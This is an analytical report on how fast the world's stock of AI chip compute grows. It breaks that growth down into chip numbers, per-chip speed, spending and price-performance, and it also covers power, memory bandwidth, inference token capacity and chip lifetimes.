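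Two record holders illustrate the even split. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each was 7.9 times as fast, for a total of 57 times the computing power. Growth was only 1.9× a year because Summit was far ahead of most other systems in 2019. According to the paper, several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and including them would probably have lowered the paper's growth rate for chip numbers.

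The researchers found that speed per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips in general, where it grew 1.38× a year at 16-bit precision. This is probably because leading systems mostly use leading chips, but that explains only why their chips are faster at any given time. For speed to grow faster too, the gap between their chips and the average buyer's must have widened, perhaps because the builders of these systems spent more on the best chips.

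The difference between 1.6× for these systems and 1.4× for Nvidia's whole stock is too small to mean much. Chip speed rises in large steps, by a factor of 2.5 from the V100 to the A100, 3.2 from the A100 to the H100, and about 2.5 from the H100 to the B200, so a measurement over a few years depends heavily on how many of these steps it includes.

### Nvidia's 2025 growth came from faster chips

The arrival of the Blackwell generation shows how much one such step can matter. Epoch AI's sales table has estimates for each type of chip, which allows a comparison of Nvidia's sales in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of performance per dollar.

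| Nvidia's sales | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97× |
| Average speed (H100e) | 0.78 | 2.30 | 2.9× |
| Computing power (H100e) | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9× |
| Spending (2025 dollars) | $26 billion | $40 billion | 1.5× |

By this estimate, Nvidia sold 3% fewer chips than a year earlier, and all of the growth in computing power came from faster chips. Blackwells made up 86% of the chips sold in the later quarter. The loss of the H20, a slow chip, exaggerates the change somewhat. It made up a quarter of Nvidia's units in the third quarter of 2024, but the US government banned its export in April 2025. Excluding the H20, the number of chips sold grew about 1.3×. With the H20 included and the likely undercount of Blackwells in the sales data corrected, the number grew about 1.1×.

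The result also depends on what counts as one chip. A Blackwell contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, while an H100 contains one. The number of dies Nvidia sold grew 1.8×, and the speed per die grew 1.6×. Chip factories therefore had to produce considerably more silicon, even though the number of finished chips hardly changed.

The split differs for the stock, which includes chips from earlier years. The same table implies that the main designers had sold 9.2 million chips by September 2024 and 19.3 million a year later. The average speed per chip rose from 0.54 to 0.86 H100e. The stock therefore grew 3.3×, with the number of chips growing 2.1× and their average speed 1.6×. The estimates for Amazon's chips were too high, but lowering them barely changes these factors.

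The increase in the number of chips accounts for 62% of the growth here, even though Nvidia's unit sales were flat. Steady sales of 2.5 million chips a quarter are enough to more than double a stock of 9 million in a year. But the same sales add proportionally less as the stock gets larger. If the industry kept selling 2.7 million chips a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips would grow only about 1.6× over the following year. Growth in the stock of compute would then depend more on chip speed, unless sales rose.

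Google's recent shipments suggest that unit sales can still grow quickly when manufacturers have enough capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 contained 65% more chips and twice the computing power. These figures imply that average performance per chip rose by about 21% (2 ÷ 1.65), from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. More chips account for 72% of that quarter's growth in computing power, and faster chips for 28%. The figures cover one quarter at one designer, so they don't establish a trend.

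### How chips became faster

Most of the gain in speed has come from circuits designed for neural network arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace the development of 102 Nvidia chips since 2006. An ordinary core in these chips multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in each clock cycle, a processor's basic time step. With Volta, in 2017, Nvidia added matrix units called Tensor Cores. Each Tensor Core multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third grid in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

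A chip's peak speed follows from its design:

peak speed = matrix units × multiply-adds per unit per cycle × 2 × cycles per second

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. By Nvidia's specifications, the V100 and the H100 compare as follows at 16-bit precision:

| | V100 | H100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 640 | 528 | 0.83× |
| Multiply-adds per unit per cycle | 64 | 512 | 8× |
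| Cycles per second | 1.53 billion | 1.83 billion | 1.2× |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 125 trillion | 989 trillion | 7.9× |

The H100 has fewer matrix units than the V100, but each does eight times as much work per cycle. A faster clock, once a major source of progress in computing, raised performance by only 20%.

Larger matrix units need more transistors, the switches that make up a chip. The V100 has about 21 billion and the H100 about 80 billion on almost the same area of silicon, because manufacturers learned to make transistors smaller. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 and is 7.9 times as fast, so better manufacturing explains a little under two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from devoting more of the chip to matrix arithmetic.

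This specialisation has disadvantages for other users. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's best chips have become slower since the H100 at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need. AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 60 times as fast as Nvidia's at this arithmetic. AI rarely needs such precise numbers, so Nvidia could use the space for circuits that its main customers value more.

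The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a die, and Nvidia's biggest dies have nearly reached that limit. Blackwell gets around it by joining two dies with a connection fast enough that software can treat them as one chip. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has twice as many dies, so each die is only about 25% faster. Most of the gain therefore comes from adding a second die, unlike the improvement from the V100 to the H100, which both have one. The extra silicon and memory also raise the price.

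Smaller number formats also make chips faster. A 16-bit number takes up twice as much memory as an 8-bit one, and multiplying it requires a larger circuit. Halving the number of bits therefore usually doubles a chip's speed, though each number is less precise. Nvidia's Tensor Cores first worked with 16-bit numbers and now also handle 8-bit and 4-bit ones.

The growth rates for the stock mostly leave out gains from switching to lower-precision numbers, since they compare chips using a fixed format. If AI developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, they can get about twice as much work from the same H100s, but the measured stock does not change. The stock's useful capacity may therefore have grown faster than its measured size.

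Comparing chips at different number formats can make progress look much faster than it is. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, was originally the claim that graphics chips become 25 times as fast every five years, or about 1.9× a year. Some versions compare older chips at 16-bit precision with newer ones at 4-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also doubt that the gains from smaller formats can continue. Halving a 4-bit format leaves 2 bits, which can represent only four values.

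Estimates of the trend differ even for a fixed number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips rose 62% a year from 2007 to 2025. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds 36% a year for AI hardware from many companies. Most of the difference comes from matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Rahman counts them as a separate improvement, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use Tensor Core speeds for every chip that has them. The higher figure is more relevant to the stock of AI compute, because AI developers use the matrix units. But it includes the one-time jump when Nvidia introduced them, which together with its first 16-bit circuits raised speed roughly tenfold.

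### Splitting growth into spending and price-performance

Chip numbers and speeds do not show how much the growth costs. Another way to split the growth of additions is:

growth factor of additions = growth factor of spending × growth factor of price-performance

Price-performance is computing power per dollar. Multiplying it by a year's spending on chips gives the computing power added that year, not the total stock, because the spending pays only for that year's chips. The result is the same as multiplying the number of chips added by their average speed. Spending is the number of chips times their average price, and price-performance is their average speed divided by that price, so the price cancels out.

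The total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold grew 2.85× between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The number of chips fell 3%, while performance per chip rose 2.94×. The same growth can also be split into a 1.52× rise in spending and a 1.88× rise in performance per dollar. Spending rose even though the number of chips didn't, because the average price of a chip went from about $25,000 to $39,000.

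Price-performance has improved for decades, at a rate that depends on which chips are compared:

| Chips compared | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics chips of all kinds | 2006 to 2021 | 33% |
| Those used in machine-learning research | 2006 to 2021 | 40% |
| Nvidia's data-center chips, at 16-bit precision | 2007 to 2025 | 41% |
| AI chips bought, weighted by spending | 2023 to 2025 | 49% |

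The first two rows come from Epoch AI's study of graphics chips. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between them and suggests that researchers may have chosen better chips over time. The third comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who found that chip prices rose about 15% a year while speeds rose 62% (1.62 ÷ 1.15 = 1.41). All three compare chips by release date. The last row, also from Epoch AI, covers the chips customers bought. Its 90% interval is wide (36% to 66%) because three years include only one complete change of chip generation.

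Another common estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips grows 30% a year. The estimate includes the cost of the server around each chip and adjusts for inflation. The largest AI supercomputers improved at about the same rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that their hardware costs grew 1.9× a year. Their computing power grew 2.5× a year, which implies that each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before.

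### Can 70% more spending explain a tripling?

The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% a year during the boom. If spending on chips grew at that rate in 2025 and price-performance improved by 30%, growth would be 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2×. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, so these two factors don't seem to account for all of the growth.

About half of the gap comes from comparing growth in additions with growth in the stock. The product of 2.2× predicts growth in additions, which actually grew 2.7×. Additions were about 4.9 million H100e in 2024, so growth of 2.2× would have brought them to 10.8 million in 2025 and raised the stock from 6.7 million to 17.5 million H100e, or 2.6×.

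The rest of the gap comes from price-performance, which improved much more than 30% in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending grew 1.63×, or nearly 1.7× before adjusting for inflation, so the assumption about spending was about right. For additions to grow 2.7×, price-performance must have improved by about 66% (2.7 ÷ 1.63 = 1.66).

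Epoch AI's own figure for that improvement is higher, at 91%. It measures performance in bit-operations, or operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Chips generally don't score higher on this measure by using smaller number formats, but the B300, the later version of Blackwell, does because it is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's prices imply that a B300 counts as about 3.9 H100s by this measure, compared with 2.5 at 8-bit precision. Counting it as 2.5 H100s lowers the improvement in 2025 from 91% to about 66%, the improvement needed to explain the growth in additions.

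Price-performance rose so much because buyers switched to Blackwell within about a year. Blackwell's share of spending on AI chips rose from 6% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, while the share of the H100 and H200 fell from 64% to 10%. A B200 costs about $37,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, but is 2.5 times as fast, so each dollar buys 1.76 times as much computing power. The two chips were released two years apart, so this is an improvement of about 33% a year. The jump in 2025 is therefore consistent with the long-run trend of 30%, since buyers received about two years of progress at once.

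Google's and Amazon's own chips also provide a lot of computing power per dollar, but they are not needed to explain the jump, since Nvidia's chips alone improved by about 68%. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times as much computing power per dollar as an H100. Part of that advantage arises because Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partner, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's large profit margin. A company renting TPUs from Google would not get them nearly as cheaply.

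The main source of growth can change from one year to the next:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Computing power in this table is measured in bit-operations. Higher spending accounts for about 85% of the growth in computing power in 2024 but 43% in 2025, or about half if the B300 is counted at its 8-bit speed. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Without those companies, spending grew about 2.7× that year, still far more than price-performance did.

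Spending growth of 70% a year and price-performance gains of 49% a year help explain why additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024 (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). If price-performance gains returned to their long-run trend of 30% a year, the same growth in spending would make additions grow 2.2× a year. Keeping growth at 2.5× would then require spending to grow about 92% a year. Future growth in additions therefore depends heavily on how much more computing power per dollar Nvidia's Rubin chips offer than Blackwell, and on how quickly customers switch to them.

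## Growth in power, memory and inference output

The growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips depends on the measure used. In the year to September 2025, the chips' total peak speed, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), grew 3.3×, but the electrical power they need grew only about 2.7×. More recently, peak speed grew 2.6× in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×.

| What is counted | Growth per year | Period | Question it suits |
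|---|---|---|---|
| Rated electrical power | 2.7× | Year to September 2025 | How much electricity do the chips need? |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 3.3× | Year to September 2025 | How much training could the chips do? |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1× | Average since 2022 | How fast could they write answers? |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.6× | One year, published November 2026 | How much training could the chips do? |
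| Capacity for AI agents | 4.6× | One year, published November 2026 | How many agents could run at once? |

Only rates for the same period are directly comparable.

### Electrical power

Power grows more slowly than computing speed because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's sales table lists the rated power of nearly every chip type. Multiplying these ratings by the number of chips sold gives about 4.1 gigawatts for all chips sold by September 2024 and 10.9 gigawatts a year later. Peak speed per watt rose about 25% over that year.

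The improvement was larger among newly sold chips. Those sold in the third quarter of 2025 needed twice as much electrical power as those sold a year earlier but had 2.9 times the computing power, a gain of more than 40% per watt. Similarly, the computing power of OpenAI's data centers roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while their electrical power roughly tripled.

The 10.9 gigawatts cover only the chips. Servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. OpenAI's data centers have about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100e, and at that ratio the chips sold by September 2025 would need about 18 gigawatts. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

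### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move each second between its memory and its processing circuits. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that the total is growing 4.1× a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5×).

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares this 4.1× annual growth in memory with 3.4× annual growth in compute capacity. The comparison probably overstates how fast memory is improving relative to compute, because the 3.4× is close to Epoch AI's growth rate for quarterly chip sales, while the 4.1× appears to be for a running total that starts from zero in 2022. The running total of computing power also grew about 4.1× a year, from 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 20 million at the end of 2025.

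Chip specifications also suggest that memory bandwidth has grown no faster than computing power. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second and a B200 has 8, or 2.4 times as much. The B200's 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H100's. Applying such figures to Nvidia's sales, excluding the H20, gives bandwidth growth of 2.0× to 2.9× between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, depending on how many of the Hopper chips were H200s, which have faster memory than H100s. The computing power of the same sales grew 3.0×.

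Memory can improve separately from arithmetic speed, because a designer can attach better memory to the same processor. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Better memory is expensive, and Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so further growth in the memory available to AI chips has to come almost entirely from higher production.

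### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) but uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The model runs on a rack of 72 GB200s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data each second. In the example, the rack handles 100 requests at once, each with a prompt of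 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

To read the prompts, the rack loads the parameters from memory once, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and applies them to all the prompts' tokens in parallel. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition for each of the 32 billion parameters, or 64 billion operations. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, this takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Comparing the tokens with one another, a step called attention, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per prompt, or 100 milliseconds for all 100 prompts.

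When a model writes, each new token depends on the one before it, so the rack has to load the parameters again for every token. For 1,000 tokens, this loading takes 868 milliseconds. At each step, the rack also has to read every request's KV cache, a stored record of the earlier text, which adds about 50 milliseconds over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes only 30 to 50 milliseconds.

| 100 requests at once | Arithmetic | Moving data |
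|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Writing the answers | 30 to 50 ms | about 920 ms |

If the rack only generated answers, its arithmetic circuits would be idle about 95% of the time. With a single user, the imbalance between loading time and calculating time is much worse. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* describes a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s, which need 27 milliseconds to load the parameters for each token and less than 0.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that each load of the parameters produces a token for every user.

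### Why arithmetic can still set the growth rate

Operators can also use the idle circuits to read new prompts while the rack writes answers to earlier ones. A full cycle of reading and writing then takes as long as the larger of two totals. For *B* requests, these are:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

data-moving time = 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The two are equal at about 869 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the rack's output, so adding users doesn't increase it. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the two are equal at only 130 requests, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

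Speculative decoding shifts the balance further towards arithmetic. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model loads its parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that this generates text about three times as fast and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2.

Epoch AI expects the slower-growing resource, which it takes to be arithmetic speed, to limit inference in the long run. Its modeling of short and long prompts gave growth in inference output of about 3.4× a year in both cases. That rate is for a fixed model and prompt length, so it leaves out gains from smaller models. It also depends on chip sales. The stock's peak arithmetic speed has since grown only 2.6× in a year, and the same reasoning would now give a similar rate for inference.

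### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The estimate covers 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the newer GB300s, which together provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumes that every chip is in a 72-chip rack and runs Kimi K2.6, that none are used for training, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second.

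Fitting the model to 111 test runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference benchmarks, cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

The range is wide mainly because it covers three prompt lengths:

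| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The number of tokens generated falls fortyfold from the first row to the last, but the total number processed falls less than threefold. Output falls mostly because the chips spend more of their time processing longer prompts.

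The figure for long prompts may be too low for AI agents, which work through a task over many requests. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes that later requests often repeat much of the earlier conversation. If the system has kept the KV cache, it doesn't have to process that text again, but Epoch AI's model treats every request as new.

### Capacity for AI agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity for agent-style inference grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Li combined chip sales data with a new measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

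If retirements were negligible, the chips added that year together had 1.6 times the 8-bit speed of the starting stock but 3.6 times its capacity to run agents, so they could do about 2.25 times as much agent work per H100e as the older chips. Better connections between chips probably explain part of this difference. Hopper servers usually link eight chips at full speed, while Blackwell racks link 72, so operators can spread a large model and its users' caches over much more memory. Epoch AI's May model considered only 72-chip racks, so its growth rate excluded any gain from replacing smaller servers.

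The index assumes that one score can represent a chip's performance on agents' work. But *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that this work varies substantially in how much arithmetic it needs relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. A different mix of tasks could therefore give a growth rate well above or below 4.6×. The result also doesn't apply to training, which has a different balance of arithmetic and memory traffic.

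Direct tests can reduce reliance on specifications. SemiAnalysis has added agentic coding traffic to its InferenceX benchmark, which runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Agents per megawatt is the more useful measure for an operator with a fixed power supply, but neither benchmark gives a world total.

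### Whether peak speed overstates progress

Critics of peak specifications argue that they exaggerate growth when new chips improve mainly at low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's recent chips allow a test:

| Change from one chip to the next | H100 to B200 | B200 to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.5× | 1.0× |
| Peak speed in the smallest format | 4.5× (8-bit to 4-bit) | 1.5× (4-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 1.0× |
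| Memory capacity | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| Rated power | 1.7× | 1.2× |

Peak speed can grow faster than inference output, most clearly in the step from the B200 to the B300, where 4-bit speed rose 50% while 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth stayed the same. In Epoch AI's Kimi example, reading a prompt takes 1 millisecond, of which about 0.7 is 4-bit arithmetic and the rest is attention, done in 8-bit numbers. A rack of B300s would cut the total to about 0.76 milliseconds, making reading 1.3 times as fast. Writing would be no faster with the same number of users, as long as memory bandwidth was the limit.

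But the objection doesn't apply to H100e, which counts a B300 the same as a B200, although the B300 draws 17% more power and costs about 16% more. Nvidia's customers still bought more B300s than B200s within a few months of the B300's release, presumably because they valued its extra memory and 4-bit speed. H100e also doesn't count the H200's faster memory, so it may understate progress in inference.

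### Supply and demand for tokens

Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures have grown roughly 10× a year.

These figures do not show that the world is about to run out of capacity, because Google's count very likely includes tokens read as well as written, and the world total probably does too. If so, 5 billion tokens a second is only 3% to 8% of the 65 to 180 billion that the Blackwell chips could read and write. With demand growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would take about two and a half to three and a half years to catch up with supply.

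The real margin is probably smaller, because companies also use these chips for training and need spare capacity for busy hours. The largest models also need more compute per token than Kimi K2.6, though many requests go to smaller models.

Epoch AI also estimated that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used as much AI as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce with the longest prompts. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long prompts. But this scenario assumes that engineers everywhere would pay for as many tokens as those at two rich technology companies.

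Prices have so far shown little sign of a general shortage. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of using the same model fell about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. This average could hide shortages of the most capable models. Providers can also ration use without raising prices, and Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak times.

Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in useful work. Zhu found that the cost of completing a task stopped falling because models that reason at length used more tokens per task. The average prompt also became about four times as long in data that Nvidia cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Longer prompts and reasoning add to the chips' workload, but many of the extra tokens may come from small models or cached text, which take much less computing.

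If token use keeps growing 10× a year while hardware capacity grows 2.6× to 4.6×, providers will have to make up the difference with spare capacity, smaller models and more efficient software.

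## How fast older chips become a small share of the stock

Older AI chips become a small share of the stock long before most of them break. If the stock keeps growing 2.5× a year, the chips in it today will provide at most 16% of its computing power in two years and about 1% in five. The lifespan of chips therefore has little effect on the growth rate for now, though it matters a great deal to the companies that pay for them.

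A chip can age in three ways. It can fail, it can keep working but earn less than it costs to run, or it can work and earn as before but become a tiny share of the total stock as newer chips are added. The last process, dilution, is the fastest.

### Dilution

If a stock *S* grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches *S* × *g*ⁿ after *n* years. The chips that made up the original stock still provide at most *S*, and less if some have retired. Therefore:

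share of the original chips after *n* years ≤ 1 ÷ *g*ⁿ

| Growth of the stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 43% | 19% | 8% | 1.6% | 5.5 years |
| 2.5× | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1.0% | 5 years |
| 3.3× | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% | 3.9 years |

The last column comes from setting 1 ÷ *g*ⁿ equal to 0.01, which gives *n* = ln 100 ÷ ln *g*. Setting the same expression equal to one half gives the doubling time. At these growth rates the doubling time is seven to ten months, so at least half of the world's AI computing power is always newer than that.

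Epoch AI relies on this arithmetic when it leaves retired chips in its sales totals.

An H100 sold in 2022 still performs as many operations per second as it did when it was new, even as its share of the stock falls.

### Nvidia's generations since 2020

The formula applies to all chips sold before a given date. A single generation's share shrinks more slowly at first, because customers keep buying its chips for a year or more after its successor appears. The table shows each generation's share of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. The rows up to 2024 come from Epoch AI's estimate of chips in use. The row for September 2025 adds the sales recorded since 2022 to the stock at the end of 2021.

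| Date | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 95% | 3% | | |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 50% | 49% | | |
| End of 2022 | 12% | 87% | | |
| End of 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | |
| End of 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | |
| September 2025 | 1% | 5% | 42% | 52% |
| September 2026 (extrapolated) | under 1% | 2% | 16% | 82% |

Volta is the best test of the formula, because almost no new Volta chips appear in the series after early 2021, when Volta had 63% of the computing power. At 2.3× annual growth, the formula gives a maximum share of 2.8% at the end of 2024. The estimated share is 2.1%, which is lower because Epoch AI assumes some of the chips had failed by then.

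Ampere's share fell a little more slowly than the formula predicts. Two years of 2.3× growth would have cut it from 87% to 16%, but it was still 21% at the end of 2024. Customers were still installing Ampere chips in early 2023, and the total grew only 1.7× that year in this series.

The older estimate of Ampere's share, 21%, is probably too high because it seems to count too many A100s. Ampere's share at the end of 2024 is about 11% when calculated from the sales data and the stock from before 2022, so part of the apparent fall from 21% to 5% by September 2025 comes from the change of method. The older estimate also shows no Blackwell chips in 2024 because it counts chips three months after their sale, whereas Blackwell's share is already about 10% in the sales data.

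Hopper fell below half of the total sooner than the generations before it. Epoch AI found that a generation usually does so about four years after its introduction, which fits Volta and Ampere. Hopper did so in the third quarter of 2025, about three years after the first H100s shipped. According to The Decoder, by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, and most of the rest came from the B300, the later version of Blackwell.

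The row for September 2026 assumes that Nvidia's stock grew as fast as the world's, which grew 2.6× in a year according to Epoch AI, and that all the added chips were Blackwell. Hopper's real share may be a little higher, because Nvidia planned to sell H200s in China in 2026. Hopper's share is smaller when chips from all designers are counted. The Hopper chips sold by September 2025 totaled 4.6 million H100e, which was 28% of the world's stock at the time and about 11% a year later.

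Old chips make up a larger share of the chip count than of computing power. By the older estimate, Ampere chips were about 42% of Nvidia's AI chips in use at the end of 2024, twice their share of the computing power.

### How long each design stays in use

Developers stop using a chip design for the largest training runs at about the age when its generation stops being a majority of the stock. Epoch AI measured the time from each design's release to the last "frontier" model trained on it, meaning a model among the ten largest by training compute when published. The median was 3.9 years for the V100 and four newer designs (range 2.3 to 4.5 years) and 2.6 years for seven earlier designs.

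These figures are slightly too high, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. The figures also exclude any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it might be used again. With only five modern designs, the median could easily change by several months once the H100 is included.

Researchers keep using older chips after those chips become a small share of the stock. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention each chip. The A100 had 15,327 mentions, almost unchanged from the year before, while the H100 and H200, both Hopper chips, together had 9,823, more than double their earlier total. Mentions of the V100 fell 34%. The A100 was still more common in papers than the Hopper chips, although they had more than eight times its total computing power by late 2025. Papers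 also appear months after the experiments they describe, so these counts lag behind actual use.

### How often chips fail

The evidence on failure comes from a few large machines. One study followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per chip. Meta reported 268 failures related to its graphics chips during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Dividing the total running time by the number of failures gives one failure per chip every nine years:

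16,384 chips × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days

Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, roughly the geometric mean of three and nine years. It noted that the three- and nine-year figures are lower bounds, because many of the recorded failures did not destroy the chip. It assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 years for individual lifetimes.

Chips may die far less often than they are interrupted. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, argues that most memory errors in these chips need only a restart, after which the chip uses a spare row of memory in place of the faulty one. Zeoli cites replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s per year.

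Those rates correspond to only six chips, four A100s and two H100s, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower. The low replacement rates show that chips rarely fail in their first few years, but they can't be converted into a lifetime, because chips may start to fail more often as they age. A failure rate of 0.36% a year would mean an average life of almost 280 years if it stayed constant.

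Experience with older chips suggests that many last at least six to eight years. Google says it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Most A100s were then about four years old or younger, which weakens the A100 claim as evidence of long life. Both companies also benefit when investors believe that chips last a long time.

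Retirements at cloud companies are better evidence because they show what the companies actually do. Zeoli reports that Microsoft stopped renting out V100s in September 2025, eight years after the chip's launch, and that Google withdrew the older P100 a year later. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason in either case. Nvidia had also dropped support for Volta chips, including the V100, from new versions of its programming software in August 2025, which makes them less attractive even if they still work.

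### Why the assumed lifetime hardly affects measured growth

Epoch AI's growth estimate for Nvidia stays at 2.3× a year whether chips last three years on average or nine. Suppose that every chip retires after exactly *L* years. The chips still running are all those ever sold, minus those sold more than *L* years ago. If total sales to date grow by a factor *g* each year, then:

chips still running = all chips ever sold × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*ᴸ)

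The term in brackets is constant, so the running stock grows exactly as fast as the total ever sold. How long chips last affects the size of the stock but not its growth rate. If both grow 2.3× a year, 92% of the computing power ever sold is still running if chips last three years, 98% if they last five and more than 99.9% if they last nine.

Chip failures reduce the size of the stock somewhat more when lifetimes vary, because some chips fail soon after they go into use, when chips of their age still make up much of the stock. With Epoch AI's standard deviation for chip lifetimes and an average life of three years, the running stock would be about 16% below the total ever sold.

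Measured growth would change if chip lifetimes changed. For example, if the average lifetime had fallen from nine years to three between 2019 and 2024, the stock would have been about 16% smaller at the end of the period, and growth over the six years would have averaged about 2.2× a year instead of 2.3×.

### When a working chip stops paying for itself

An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to operate, of which about $0.05 is electricity and most of the rest is data center space. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the chip in 2020. Six years later it rents for $1.02 to $1.58, still two and a half to four times its operating cost.

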